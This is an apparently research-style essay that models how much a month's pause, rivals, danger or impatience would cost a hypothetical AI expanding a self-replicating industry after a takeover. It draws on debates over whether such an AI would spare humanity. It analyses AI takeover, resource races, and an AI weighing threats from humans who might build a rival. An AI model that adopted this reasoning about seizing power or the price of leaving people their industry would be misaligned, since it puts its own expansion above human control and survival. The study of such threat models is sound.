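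Suppose first that the industry switches to weekly doubling once it has built enough plant to learn how, which happens at its tenth doubling, whatever the date. A 30-day growth pause in year 2 then delays the switch and all later growth by 30 days. A 30-day pause during the weekly stage also delays later growth by 30 days. The speed-up doesn't change the length of the delay because the speed of growth still depends only on the industry's size.

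The same is true of the speed-up in Binder's second part, where the mix of industries shifts towards heavy machinery. A pause in growth also pauses this shift, which then resumes where it left off.

There is one complication. Experience curves usually count everything an industry has ever produced, and during a growth pause the existing plant keeps producing. If ordinary running counts as practice, the industry comes out of the pause a little better at its work than it went in. Let Q be total past output, K the amount of plant, and n the number of times Q must double before growth becomes twice as fast. Then

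dQ/dt = K and dK/dt = c·Q^(1/n)·K,

where c is a constant. For a short pause well before maturity, the final delay comes out at (n + 1)/(n + 2) of the pause. With Davidson and Hadshar's range of one to five doublings, a 30-day pause costs between 20 and 26 days. This is generous to the industry, since a year of smelting metal probably teaches it less about building smelters than a year of building them would. During a full stop there is no practice at all, and the final delay is the full 30 days.

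### If research carries on through the pause

Now suppose that weekly doubling becomes possible in year 10 because researchers have found better methods, whether or not the industry grew in the meantime. During the 30-day pause in year 2, the industry loses 30/365, or about 0.08, of a doubling. At year 10, it is about 5.5% smaller than it would have been, but it switches to weekly doubling on the original date. It then makes up the missing 0.08 of a doubling in 0.08 of a week, or about 0.6 days.

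In general,

final delay = length of pause × early growth rate / late growth rate.

If the growth rate r depends on the date, then dK/dt = r(t)·K, and the logarithm of the industry's size K rises by the area under the curve of r. A pause removes a slice of that area, as wide as the pause is long and as high as the early growth rate. The industry has to make up the same area at the end, where the curve is higher, so catching up takes less time than the pause did. The catch-up time equals the length of the pause times the early growth rate, divided by the late growth rate. This is exact if r stays constant during the pause and during the catch-up.

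The result also holds when growth slows as the industry nears its limit, provided that the slowing depends on the industry's size. Growth then follows dK/dt = r(t)·f(K), and only r, the part that depends on the date, goes into the formula.

A 30-day pause in the weekly stage still sets the industry back 30 days, because the industry makes up the lost growth no faster than it would have grown without the pause. The setback from the early pause is therefore about 1/52 as long as the setback from the late one, which is the opposite of the claim that restraint sets the industry back most at the start. The table compares the cases.

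| What the speed-up depends on | 30-day pause in year 2 | 30-day pause during weekly doubling |
|---|---|---|
| How much plant the industry has built | 30 days | 30 days |
| Research, which continues during the pause | 0.6 days | 30 days |
| Research, which stops during the pause | 30 days | 30 days |

How far an early pause sets the industry back depends on how fast growth eventually becomes. If the industry eventually doubles every 16 days, as in Binder's solar design, the pause sets it back 1.3 days. If it never doubles faster than every six months, the middle of Binder's range for existing and past methods, the pause sets it back 15 days.

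### Which cause is likelier?

Records of falling costs are a poor guide to whether costs fall with production or with time. Suppose a factory's total output doubles every two years and its costs halve every six. Costs could then be described as halving with every three doublings of output or as halving every six years, and both descriptions would fit the record perfectly. To tell them apart, an analyst would need a period when production stalled while research continued, or the other way round. The table of experience curves in Forethought's note doesn't separate out such periods.

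In that table, the figures for the whole economy and for computer chips come from Bloom and colleagues, who measured cumulative research spending rather than units made. The middle value of three doublings, which the faster growth above relies on, is therefore a measure of research. Davidson and Hadshar treat it as an experience curve by assuming that research spending doubles whenever the number of robots does. But during a pause, research could continue while the number of robots stayed the same.

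They guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. At that rate, its efficiency doubled at least one and a half times during the six years in which the number of robots last doubled. On their experience curves, one doubling in number should bring at most one doubling in efficiency. Something other than building robots therefore seems to have helped, perhaps research or progress in neighbouring industries, although guesses this rough are only weak evidence.

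Binder's historical tables give reason to doubt both explanations. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he calculates how fast the US economy of each period could have copied itself with free labour, and finds that the rate has more than halved since 1947. Seventy years of practice and research made goods cheaper largely by replacing workers with more machinery, so each unit of output now needs more equipment. Experience curves measure falling costs, but costs can fall without machines being able to multiply any faster. An AI that wanted faster copying would direct its research at that, but the past gives little idea of how quickly it would succeed.

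Some research takes time however large the industry is. Binder's one-year battery relies on a catalyst that has so far lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, and the direct way to find out whether it lasts a year is to run it for a year. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, Phil Trammell similarly argues that more engineers will improve an assembly line faster, but there is a limit to what any number of them can achieve in five minutes. The closer research is to such a limit, the less it matters whether the industry grows in the meantime, and the better the catch-up formula applies.

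Other research does need a large industry. Davidson and Hadshar expect that some technologies won't be developed until there is enough physical plant for the experiments. Binder expects AI minds to far outnumber human ones within a few doublings and to transform production with their inventions, but the industry must first make the chips those minds need. The long history of the world economy is also consistent with this. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* notes that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings must have taken millennia. But knowledge accumulated over time as the economy grew, so we can't tell from the historical record whether the larger economy or the greater knowledge sped up growth.

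Research probably matters more than experience when an AI is only starting to build its own industry. At that stage, the AI does its thinking on computers that already exist, and a handful of new factories would add little to them. If growth pauses then, the AI loses practice in building and some physical experiments, but almost no thinking. Late in the expansion, when the AI's industry has built most of its computers, a pause also holds back the supply of new ones for research.

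Real cases will fall between the two extremes. Let the pause last d days and delay the better methods by x days. In the two-speed example,

final delay = x + (d − x) × early growth rate / late growth rate.

If a 30-day pause delays the switch to weekly doubling by ten days, it delays maturity by 10.4 days. Each day of research delay adds almost a full day to the delay in maturity, while each day of lost growth alone adds less than half an hour.

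### Pauses that stop research too

Pausing research while growth continues therefore delays the industry's maturity far more than pausing growth while research continues. In the example, a 30-day pause in research alone would leave the industry doubling yearly for an extra 30 days before the better methods arrived. It would gain 0.08 of a doubling in that time and mature 29.4 days late. Pausing growth alone would delay maturity by 0.6 days, and pausing both would delay it by the full 30.

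This matters for Matolcsi's proposal, in which a young AI delays large-scale expansion while it rewrites its code to spare humanity. If the AI keeps designing solar panels and factories during the pause, it can regain most of the lost growth later. But it has to make its commitment before it is intelligent enough to tell whether its world is a simulation, so it may have to delay research that would make it more intelligent. It would lose little if it could keep improving its engineering without that research, but it would lose nearly the whole length of the pause if better engineering required a more intelligent AI.

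## When do rivals, danger or impatience make an early delay expensive?

A month's delay takes about one part in twelve billion from an AI's billion-year future if the AI has no rivals, nothing threatens to destroy it before it matures, and it is patient enough to value distant output as much as output today. If any of these conditions fails, the same delay can take far more.

Rivals, danger and impatience don't always make an early pause worse than a late one. Danger does if it fades as the industry grows. In a race, the loss depends on how fast the rivals are growing when they divide up the resources. For an impatient AI, the timing of a pause makes little difference until the last few doublings of its industry.

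### Losing ground to a rival

Suppose two industries are the same size and have the same doubling time, T. One pauses growth for a time d while the other carries on. The paused industry is then 2^(−d/T) times the size of its rival. If both keep doubling until they have used up everything within reach, each multiplies by the same factor, so their final shares follow their sizes. A 30-day pause has these effects:

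| Doubling time | Size compared with the rival | Final share |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 94% | 49% |
| 30 days | 50% | 33% |
| 16 days | 27% | 21% |
| One week | 5% | 5% |

A delayed industry permanently loses whatever a rival claims in the meantime, whereas without rivals it would still get everything, only later. Binder applies the same arithmetic to countries, calculating that if production doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start has four times its rival's production.

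The loss from a pause depends on the pace of growth, and size doesn't appear in the formula. At one doubling a year, a pause causes the same loss for two seeds with four factories each as for two industries with a million each. An early pause may therefore cause a smaller loss than a late one if growth later speeds up.

If two rival industries double every year for ten doublings and then every week for twenty, the effect of an early pause by one of them depends on why growth speeds up. If the faster methods come from research that continues during the pause, a 30-day pause in year 2 leaves the paused industry with 49% of the two industries' combined final size. The same pause during weekly doubling leaves it with 5%. But if growth speeds up because the industry has built more plant, the early pause also leaves it with 5%, because it reaches weekly doubling 30 days after its rival.

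By contrast, an AI that withholds a resource it needs during the seed stage of a race could lose much of its final share. If two rivals have four factories each and one leaves two of its own unused, it has half its rival's plant and ends up with a third of the total. With 4,096 factories each, leaving two unused still gives it 49.99%. The early loss is greater if larger industries grow faster. The smaller industry then falls a year behind, while its rival's stage of weekly doubling lasts only twenty weeks, so the rival claims nearly everything before the smaller one speeds up.

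### How much do a few days matter?

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argues that developing a couple of days faster hardly increases what a society as a whole eventually gets, but can give one competitor a much larger share. Powerful AIs in a conflict might therefore have to develop quickly or take resources from people to win. He thinks this is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

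By the formula above, a competitor with a two-day lead over an equal rival gets 50.1% of the total if both double once a year, 55% if they double once a week, and 80% if they double once a day. Christiano's argument therefore holds only if growth is extremely fast or a modest advantage is enough to win nearly everything.

War might be such a contest. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss how having twice a rival's GDP could mean a thirty-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. If industry doubled every week, a one-week pause would let a rival of equal size become twice as large. Soares, replying to Christiano, doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources. He thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage more easily than Christiano believes, which would make any such conflict short.

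Greenblatt also makes an exception for races in his notes for Redwood Research. A very weak wish to keep people alive might not save them if several AIs were competing in a massive industrial race and couldn't coordinate, and if any one of them would lose a substantial share of its resources by keeping people alive. If keeping people alive delayed an AI by a month, it would lose about 90% of its share at weekly doubling, but only about 3% at yearly doubling. A race among slowly growing seeds therefore doesn't meet the condition of a substantial loss unless the delay carries over into a faster stage.

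### Could a leader leave everyone behind?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson looks at the same problem for countries. An economy eight times the size of another stays eight times the size if both grow exponentially at the same rate, but the ratio rises if larger economies double faster.

His example uses the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k is a constant. This is the earlier faster-than-exponential rule, f(K) = rK², solved for size over time. If one economy starts twice as large as another, the smaller one has only doubled by the time the equation gives the larger one infinite output. No real economy would get that far, but the leader could be far ahead before it reached any physical limit.

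Davidson considers several reasons why a leader might not outgrow the rest of the world. Countries that trade grow as a bloc, so a leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else combined. The United States has about a quarter, but it and its allies together have more than half. No country makes everything it needs, and in his example cutting off trade temporarily reduces everyone's output to a third.

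He finds copying the most convincing objection. A country that is behind can adopt technologies without discovering them itself, and stopping it would take a large, coordinated effort. Copying makes an early pause less harmful because the paused industry has longer to catch up before the rivals divide the resources.

Even a large lead might be temporary because, as Davidson notes, the leader will eventually reach the limits of technology and other countries will then catch up. The leader could make its lead permanent by claiming the solar system's resources first. Davidson doesn't settle whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources. If it could, a small lead when countries begin claiming them would be worth far more than the table shows.

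Davidson's appendix gives an example in which a one-month pause determines whether a company ends up with more physical capital than the rest of the world. The company has a monopoly on advanced AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, and expects to keep the monopoly for nine months. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with $512 trillion, more than the $400 trillion he estimates for the rest of the world. A one-month pause would leave it with $256 trillion, whether the pause came in the first month or the last. Davidson thinks it unlikely that a company could overtake the rest of the world this way.

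### What happens to small leads in simulations?

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulates a leader and a follower. The model tracks the gaps between them in AI technology, how widely they use it, and hardware. Better technology can lead to wider use, which brings experience that improves the technology further. Higher income also pays for more hardware. Copying and other pressures tend to narrow the gaps.

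In each run, the leader starts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months ahead of the follower. About a fifth of the runs have conditions under which the gap eventually closes, and the length of the head start barely changes that share. But a longer head start makes extreme gaps more common. When investment responds quickly, the share of runs in which the leader has at least 100 times the follower's income by year 20 rises from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a 24-month one.

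These shares depend on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose, so they aren't probabilities of real-world events. One parameter controls whether a technology gap tends to widen or narrow by itself, and Sytsma draws it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. The gap tends to widen when the value is positive, which the choice of range alone makes true in about five-eighths of the runs. Those runs produce 96% of the hundredfold gaps.

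Sytsma also tests what happens when the follower tries to hold the leader back. If the follower waits until the leader has five times its income, the strongest measures prevent a hundredfold gap in about 12% of the self-feeding cases and 93% of the others. Acting earlier raises the 12% to about 25%.

This supports acting early in a rivalry, which isn't the same as acting while an industry is small. Two equal industries near maturity are still early in their rivalry, because neither has pulled ahead.

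### Could rivals agree to wait?

A pause reduces an industry's share only if its rival keeps growing. *The Selfish Moratorium* questions the common view that if one country stops developing superintelligence, a country that continues wins everything. It introduces *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a formal analysis in which Roussel and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

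In the two-industry model, if both sides pause for 30 days, each keeps half of the total and loses only the month. Cheating is more tempting when growth is faster. A side that secretly kept growing during the pause would raise its share from 50% to about 51% if industry doubles every year, or to 95% if it doubles every week. An agreement should be easier to keep during the seed stage, when growth is slow, as long as neither side could turn a 30-day lead into a much larger one once growth sped up.

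*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a different bargain, in which the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact is self-enforcing, so it needs no outside authority. But when the rewards for getting ahead are high, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them falls within a certain range.

Binder doubts that many countries would all hold back. Even if the United States and China both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI systems it needed. A country that defied them could be vastly richer within a few years, so the temptation would persist. This objection is stronger against a permanent halt than against a 30-day pause, which gives other countries little time to build an industry from nothing.

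AIs may also have reasons for restraint that don't depend on trust. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them join together to outgrow the other 49, 26 of the winners could then do the same to the remaining 25, so people might prefer a rule under which nobody outgrows anyone. In Forethought's analysis, he suggests that AI could also let countries make promises they couldn't later break. If AIs could make such promises to one another, the race in Greenblatt's exception might never start.

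### Danger that fades as the industry grows

An AI might also want to grow quickly because something could destroy or displace it before its industry matures. If the risk of such a disaster is a constant rate h per year, the AI's chance of avoiding one for d years is e^(−hd).

Suppose that the danger depends only on the industry's size, K. A pause of length d at that size keeps the AI exposed to the danger h(K) for an extra d. It doesn't change how long the industry spends at any other size, so it multiplies the chance of reaching maturity by

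e^(−h(K)d).

An early pause hurts the AI more than a later one if larger industries are safer, but the timing makes no difference if the danger is the same at every size.

For illustration, let the danger start at 10% a year and halve with each yearly doubling. Without a pause, the AI has about an 87% chance of reaching maturity. A 30-day pause reduces that chance by the following proportions:

| Pause starts at | Danger per year at that size | Loss from the pause |
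|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 10% | 0.8% |
| Year 2 | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Year 10 | 0.01% | 0.0008% |
| Year 20 | 0.00001% | 0.0000008% |

In this example, the first pause loses the AI about a million times as much as the last, and the early loss is large. A full stop of 30 days loses less than a ten-billionth of a billion-year future through lost output, but at year 0 the danger also removes 0.8% of the AI's chance of having that future at all. Danger remains the larger part of the loss for the first 26 years.

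Withholding a resource early does even more damage. If the AI has to give up half its plant at the start, it needs an extra doubling to get back to its original size, and it faces more danger than it originally did while it recovers. Its chance of reaching maturity falls from 87% to 75%. Giving up the same amount of plant in year 20 makes almost no difference.

There is some reason to think that the danger from humans falls as an AI grows more powerful. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano thinks that a weak AI might struggle to stop people from being a threat, but that the problem would be negligible for a very powerful one. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans far below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

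But an AI can be strong before it has much industry. In Matolcsi's proposal, the AI has already taken over the world and can prevent people from building a rival, so it may be fairly safe even when its own self-replicating industry has only four factories. Pausing construction at that point would then add little danger, though a pause before the AI had secured its position could add much more.

Soares worries that people might build another superintelligence if an existing AI left them free to do so. That danger could depend more on the date than on the size of the AI's industry. If it does, and if the AI is safe once its industry matures, then any pause that postpones maturity by 30 days adds 30 more days of danger at the end of its growth, whether the AI paused early or late.

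The danger could also rise for a while as the AI's industry grows. Davidson notes in Forethought's company example that a government would have strong national security reasons to intervene as the company gained industrial power. The worst time to pause would then be midway, when the AI had enough industry to alarm others but not enough to protect itself.

Some dangers come from the AI's own haste. Matolcsi's AI pauses expansion to make sure its successors will have the right goals. In the example above, a 30-day pause for this check at the start would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of getting through the later dangers by more than about 0.8%. An AI that skipped the check to avoid outside danger could end up less safe.

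### How impatient does an AI have to be?

An impatient AI values output less the longer it has to wait. If its discount rate is r, output that arrives after a time t is worth e^(−rt) times as much as the same output now. Postponing all future output by d multiplies its value by e^(−rd), so the delay costs

1 − e^(−rd)

of that future's value. For a very small loss, this is almost exactly r × d. A month is a twelfth of a year, so it costs more than a millionth when r/12 is greater than 0.000001. The discount rate only has to exceed 0.000012, or about 0.0012% a year.

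An AI that discounts future output by 0.0012% a year is extraordinarily patient by human standards. At that rate, output has to be almost 58,000 years away before it loses half its value. At 5% a year, output loses half its value in about 14 years, and a one-month delay reduces its value by about 0.4%, more than 4,000 times Greenblatt's threshold of one part in a million.

Greenblatt lists as another exception the case where a month's delay would lose an AI much more than a millionth of what it values, since a tiny wish to spare people may not be enough then. He notes that several kinds of preferences could have this effect without being impatience in the ordinary sense. Lasting danger could have the same effect. An AI that faces a constant danger of 0.0012% a year, with no prospect of safety, should weigh delay as it would with a discount rate of the same size.

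Impatience does little to make the seed stage special. A full stop postpones everything that comes after it, and nearly all of the industry's output comes late. In the thirty-year example, even an AI with a 5% discount rate gets only about 2% of its total discounted output before year 28. Viewed from the start, a short full stop in year 28 therefore loses about 98% as much discounted output as one in year 0. A growth pause still loses less near maturity, as it does for a patient AI.

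Greenblatt adds that most kinds of impatience make an AI less likely to seize power, because much of what it hoped to gain may have lost its value by the time the takeover is complete. An impatient AI also has more reason to accept a deal with people, which can give it something sooner. If it discounts the future at 5% a year, output thirty years away is worth only 22% as much to it as the same output today, so it could prefer a smaller, immediate offer to a long industrial expansion.

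This reassurance is much weaker if the AI is only mildly impatient. At a discount rate of 0.0012% a year, output thirty years away keeps 99.96% of its value, so the AI has almost as much reason to seize power as a perfectly patient one. Even at 1% a year, that output keeps 74% of its value, while the loss from a month's delay is over 800 times Greenblatt's threshold. Across a wide range of discount rates, an AI would still find conquest worth the wait but wouldn't delay a month for a one-in-a-million preference. Greenblatt gives around a 20% chance that impatience, an uncoordinated race or some kind of irrationality would make a small motivation insufficient.

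## How much of Earth's existing industry does a seed need?

A seed probably needs something from nearly every branch of Earth's industry, but only a tiny share of what each branch makes. An industry can double every year only if it can get all of its parts every year, and most of the small factories that engineers have sketched can't make all their own parts, at least at first. They import a few percent, mostly electronics, and the supply of these imports can limit how long the industry keeps doubling.

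### How a few missing parts stop the doubling

Suppose a share v of the mass of each new machine has to come from outside, and outside suppliers deliver m tonnes a day. However much plant the industry has, it can't add more than m/v tonnes a day. If it would otherwise grow at a rate r, then

dK/dt = rK or m/v, whichever is smaller.

While the industry is small, rK is the smaller of the two and growth is exponential. Once K reaches m/(rv), growth becomes linear, and the industry adds the same tonnage every year.

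If 5% of each machine's mass comes from outside and a tonne of parts arrives each day, the industry can add 20 tonnes of plant a day, or about 7,300 tonnes a year. An industry that doubles every year reaches that limit when it weighs about 10,500 tonnes. A 100-tonne seed reaches that size in under seven years. By year 30 it weighs about 180,000 tonnes, compared with 107 billion tonnes if it had kept doubling every year.

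So a supply limit that doesn't affect a small seed can stop a larger one. The table shows when the limit takes effect for other import shares, again assuming a supply of one tonne of parts a day and a 100-tonne seed that doubles every year.

| Share of parts from outside | Most plant it can add per day | Size at which the limit binds | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 tonnes | 2,600 tonnes | 4.7 |
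| 5% | 20 tonnes | 10,500 tonnes | 6.7 |
| 1% | 100 tonnes | 53,000 tonnes | 9.0 |
| 0.05% | 2,000 tonnes | 1.05 million tonnes | 13.4 |

Halving the imported share lets the industry double once more before it reaches the limit, and so does doubling the deliveries. Cutting the imported share a hundredfold, from 5% to 0.05%, adds less than seven years of growth. The limit disappears only if the industry imports nothing or deliveries grow along with it.

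A supply limit also changes how much a pause delays growth. Suppose the industry can store parts that it doesn't need yet. The 100-tonne seed gets far more parts than it can use in its early years, so it can draw on that surplus later and keep doubling until it weighs about 69,000 tonnes, midway through its tenth year. After that it can build only as fast as parts arrive. If it pauses growth for 30 days in year 2 while deliveries continue, it uses up its surplus a little over a month later, and from then on it is the size it would have been without the pause. If deliveries also stop for those 30 days, the industry ends up 600 tonnes smaller than it would have been and stays 30 days behind.

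Growth can even stop, because imported parts wear out. If they last ten years, an industry with a 5% import share has to import 0.5% of its mass every year to replace them. At 73,000 tonnes, the replacements use up the whole tonne a day of imports and leave none for new machines.

Consumables have the same effect. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) lists high-purity reagents, electrodes, process gases and laboratory reference samples among the supplies that a growing space industry must account for. It also calculates when a plant in space will have saved as much imported mass as was shipped from Earth to start it. Each tonne of local output replaces an import, but producing it uses some imported supplies and requires power equipment. If these weigh more than the imports replaced over a given period, the plant can't make up its starting mass in that period, however much it produces.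 A factory could therefore make nearly all its own parts and still depend on regular shipments to keep running.

### What engineers have designed

Most of the figures people quote for self-replicating factories, including the 100-tonne seed and the one-year copying time, come from NASA's 1980 summer study, where both were assumptions. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, the team chose 100 tonnes as a trial value between a 433-tonne design for an interstellar probe and earlier estimates of 15 to 107 tonnes for lunar factories that could copy only part of themselves. It was also roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. The team chose one year for similar reasons, then added up the components of a seed that could make 100 tonnes of its own parts a year and got between 63 and 146 tonnes. This calculation checked whether the assumptions were consistent with a rough design, using component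 figures that the team called crude estimates.

The one-year doubling time is measured in working years. The study's growth table allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory on the Moon is in the dark half the time. The factory therefore doubles every two calendar years, half as fast as usually described. It could grow faster if new machines started work before a whole copy was ready. In that case, the table shows 12,367 factories after ten working years instead of 512.

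For raw materials, the study measured closure by how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory must process to make one kilogram of itself. A factory built from the 84 elements that American industry used would have to process 2,984 kilograms to supply itself completely. The team's own design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms. In each case, between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil supplied more than 90% of the factory's mass, so most of the soil was needed only for the remainder.

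Making the parts is harder to assess. Every machine that fills a gap in the factory has parts of its own, and some of those may need further machines. If each part on the parts list adds x new ones on average, the complete list is 1/(1 − x) times as long as the original. That makes it twice as long if x is 0.5 and ten times as long if x is 0.9. If x is 1 or more, the list never ends, and no finite seed can copy itself. The team argued that a finite list exists, since Earth's industry as a whole makes all its own machines, but didn't know how small it could be.

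Earlier studies had found that a space factory could make 90% to 96% of what it needed, but those factories made other products and didn't have to copy themselves. The team called the remaining 4% to 10% "vitamin parts". These are light and hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. For the near term, the team thought it might be better to keep shipping these parts from Earth than to try to have the factory make everything itself.

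L5 News' *Off Planet Industry* gives the example of a space factory that takes in 143,000 tons of material from the Moon and 4,900 tons from Earth, and turns out 100,000 tons of product. The imports from Earth equal about 5% of the output. They include 3,500 tons of parts for klystrons, which are tubes that generate microwaves, and 700 tons of power-converter parts. The smallest item is 21 tons of dopants, the trace elements that make silicon work as a semiconductor. Dopants are only about one part in 7,000 of all the inputs, but the factory can't get them on the Moon in usable form.

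Other designs vary widely. In the Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980), a workshop group proposed a 37-ton lunar installation that could copy its processing plant, machine shop and mass driver (an electric launcher) in 90 days. That is much faster than NASA's figure, but it covers only the main plant. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) describes an earlier factory design as only 80% closed, and notes that a fully closed factory would need more kinds of machinery and so would weigh more. At 80% closure, growing one 100-tonne factory into 1,024 would require over 20,000 tonnes of parts from Earth.

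More recent work tries to avoid the problem through simple design. The lunar factory in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* recycles all of its chemical reagents, and its designers choose technologies that the factory could make from local material, even if better ones exist. This is a sensible response to the last-tenth problem, but it takes more power. Each 20-tonne module draws two megawatts, or 100 kilowatts per tonne, about six times the nominal figure for the NASA seed.

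All of these designs exist only on paper, and their masses differ by a factor of five. The parts a seed can't make itself are more consistent across the designs. They form a small, light and very varied set, with electronics at the top of the list.

### Why electronics come last

Computer chips weigh almost nothing, so they are easy to ship while the industry is small. A chip plant would be a large burden for a small seed and would produce very little by weight, so the seed grows faster without one. Later, the industry will need more chips than anyone can send.

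The lunar plan of Metzger and colleagues deals with this by starting with a factory that can't copy itself and adding the missing capabilities over six generations. The first landing is about 7.7 tonnes of diggers, chemical plants, 3D printers and humanoid robots, run by operators on Earth. Roughly 400 kilograms of that is electronics, again about 5%. The second generation's machines are cruder and two and a half times as heavy, because the first set can only make poor alloys.

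The third generation makes 90% of its own electronics, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth all of them. The third also has to set aside 80 tonnes of construction equipment so that the fourth can build dust-free laboratories. The fourth then uses chips sent from Earth to build lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. These machines make chips that are cruder than Earth's but good enough to run machinery on the Moon.

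If the industry grows as fast as it can, people have to land 41 tonnes in all, and it ends up with 40,000 tonnes of plant and 100,000 robots. In another version, it deliberately stops manufacturing for part of each generation, which halves its average manufacturing rate. This keeps its mass near 100 tonnes until it can make everything itself, so that it won't need large imports before then. That version needs only 12 tonnes from Earth, but finishes with 156 tonnes of plant and 60 robots, which Metzger and colleagues count as a setback of about eight years. How harmful this early delay is overall depends on how scarce launches are.

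The plan is optimistic in places. It assumes that robots will become skilled enough to build a lithography machine on the Moon as easily as people build one on Earth. It also assumes faster 3D printers than were commercially available when Metzger and colleagues wrote. With those printers, each generation would have taken up to ten years instead of two. Slower robots would double the landed mass to about 83 tonnes or add six to eight years to the programme.

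Nothing about today's chip industry suggests that a seed could easily make its own chips. ASML, a Dutch company, has long been the only firm selling the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it gets their mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. No country makes advanced chips entirely by itself. A pump or a digger can run on much older chips, but an economy run by AI needs advanced chips in bulk for the AI itself. The difficulty of making them may therefore matter more to the fear, raised by some readers of Binder's series, that chips would hold up the whole expansion.

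A seed can get round this by using a stockpile. With electronics at 5% of its mass, 500 tonnes in a warehouse are enough for 10,000 tonnes of new plant. It can also rely on computers on Earth, which Freitas and Gilbreath note could direct the factory by radio. The seed would then still replicate its machinery but would receive its instructions from Earth. A signal takes about two and a half seconds to travel to the Moon and back. An AI that already runs on the world's data centres could direct a seed there for years without adding any advanced chips, but it would need those data centres and their power supply to stay intact.

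### The Mercury plan

The most ambitious timetable for a solar-system industry seems to need almost nothing to start with. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe how a civilisation could take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They power machines that dig up rock and throw it into space, where factories turn half of it into collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury to power more digging.

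Armstrong and Sandberg assume that each load of material takes five years to become a working collector. Power therefore rises in five-year steps at first, then gradually smooths into exponential growth. They calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years.

The plan requires very fast growth, even with five-year cycles. To go from one square kilometre to a full swarm, the collector area has to double about 55 times, or once every seven months on average. There are only a little over six cycles, so each one has to multiply the area several hundredfold.

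That is possible in theory because sunlight near Mercury is strong. The first square kilometre of panels delivers about three gigawatts, and the plan allocates a tenth of this to launching rock. Launching a kilogram off the planet takes about nine megajoules, so the first array can launch around a million tonnes a year. Half of that is enough to make over a hundred more square kilometres of collectors as thin as the design requires.

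But machines have to dig, refine and launch that million tonnes, and the plan doesn't include a source for the first ones. The 1980 Space Studies Institute workshop considered a lunar process plant that would handle 40 times its own mass a year. At that rate, a million tonnes a year takes at least 25,000 tonnes of process plant, not counting the mines, the launchers and the factories in orbit. A 100-tonne seed would have to double eight times to reach that mass. So the 31 years start with a sizeable industry already at work on Mercury, and the calculation depends on its machinery keeping pace with its power supply.

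Armstrong and Sandberg openly assume that people can automate any task they can perform, including building new factories. They also say that a major government could start a small version of the mining operation today. But that government could use all of Earth's industry to build the first machines and replace whatever broke.

Heat may also slow the end of the schedule. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, thequantummilkman points out that the plan eventually sends much of the Sun's output to one small planet. At full power, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate the heat away, and no known solid survives much above 4,000. The blogger estimates that heat would limit the work after about two decades and add decades to millennia. Builders could avoid some of this by using lighter collectors, which would let them leave most of the planet in place, or by moving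 to cold asteroids. If the heat problem is real, the start matters less to the overall timetable, because a few extra years spent building the first machines are a large share of a 31-year project but a tiny share of one that lasts centuries.

### The price of leaving people their factories

An AI that could take over all of Earth's industry might leave part of it to people. If the industry can grow from any share of its original size, the withheld-resource formula gives a setback of one doubling if the AI starts with half, and about 6.6 doublings if it starts with 1%.

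As with a pause, the time the AI needs to make up the lost doublings depends on why its growth speeds up. If growth speeds up through building more plant, the AI makes them up at the slow early pace, which the table sets at one doubling a year. If it speeds up through research that goes on regardless, the AI makes them up at the faster later pace, set at one doubling a week.

| What the AI starts with | Doublings lost | Made up at the early pace | Made up at the later pace |
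|---|---|---|---|
| Half of existing industry | 1 | 1 year | 1 week |
| A tenth | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 3.3 weeks |
| 1% | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 6.6 weeks |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 years | 10 weeks |
| One 100-tonne seed | 25 | 25 years | 25 weeks |

The last row uses Freitas and Gilbreath's estimate of the yearly output of all human industry, roughly four billion tons. A seed that makes 100 tonnes a year needs about 25 doublings to match that.

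The last column is the more doubtful of the two, because a 100-tonne seed gives researchers little to experiment with and the better methods might not arrive on time. With half or a tenth of the world's industry, the AI should be able to do nearly all the same research.

Metzger and colleagues offer a rough comparison for the last row. They expect the fifth generation of their lunar industry to use about 10¹⁵ joules a year, a hundred-thousandth of what the United States uses. If its energy use then triples every year, it overtakes the United States in 11 years. Including the time needed to reach the fifth generation, an industry that began with a few dozen tonnes from Earth would reach American scale two to three decades after the first landing. This estimate isn't independent support, because their work builds on the 1980 study and both are optimistic about robots. It does suggest that an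 AI that left people nearly all of their industry would face a delay of decades rather than centuries at the early pace.

An AI's share of industry also has to contain the right mix of plant. The formula treats plant as divisible, but half of the world's only supplier of a particular mirror would be useless. Suppose the AI gets half of the steelworks and 1% of the chip plants, and every new machine needs both steel and chips in fixed proportions. The supply of chips then limits its growth. Nobody knows how small a complete set of factories could be, but a well-chosen thousandth of the world's factories might lack very little, while an arbitrary tenth would probably leave out something essential and might not be able to copy itself at all.

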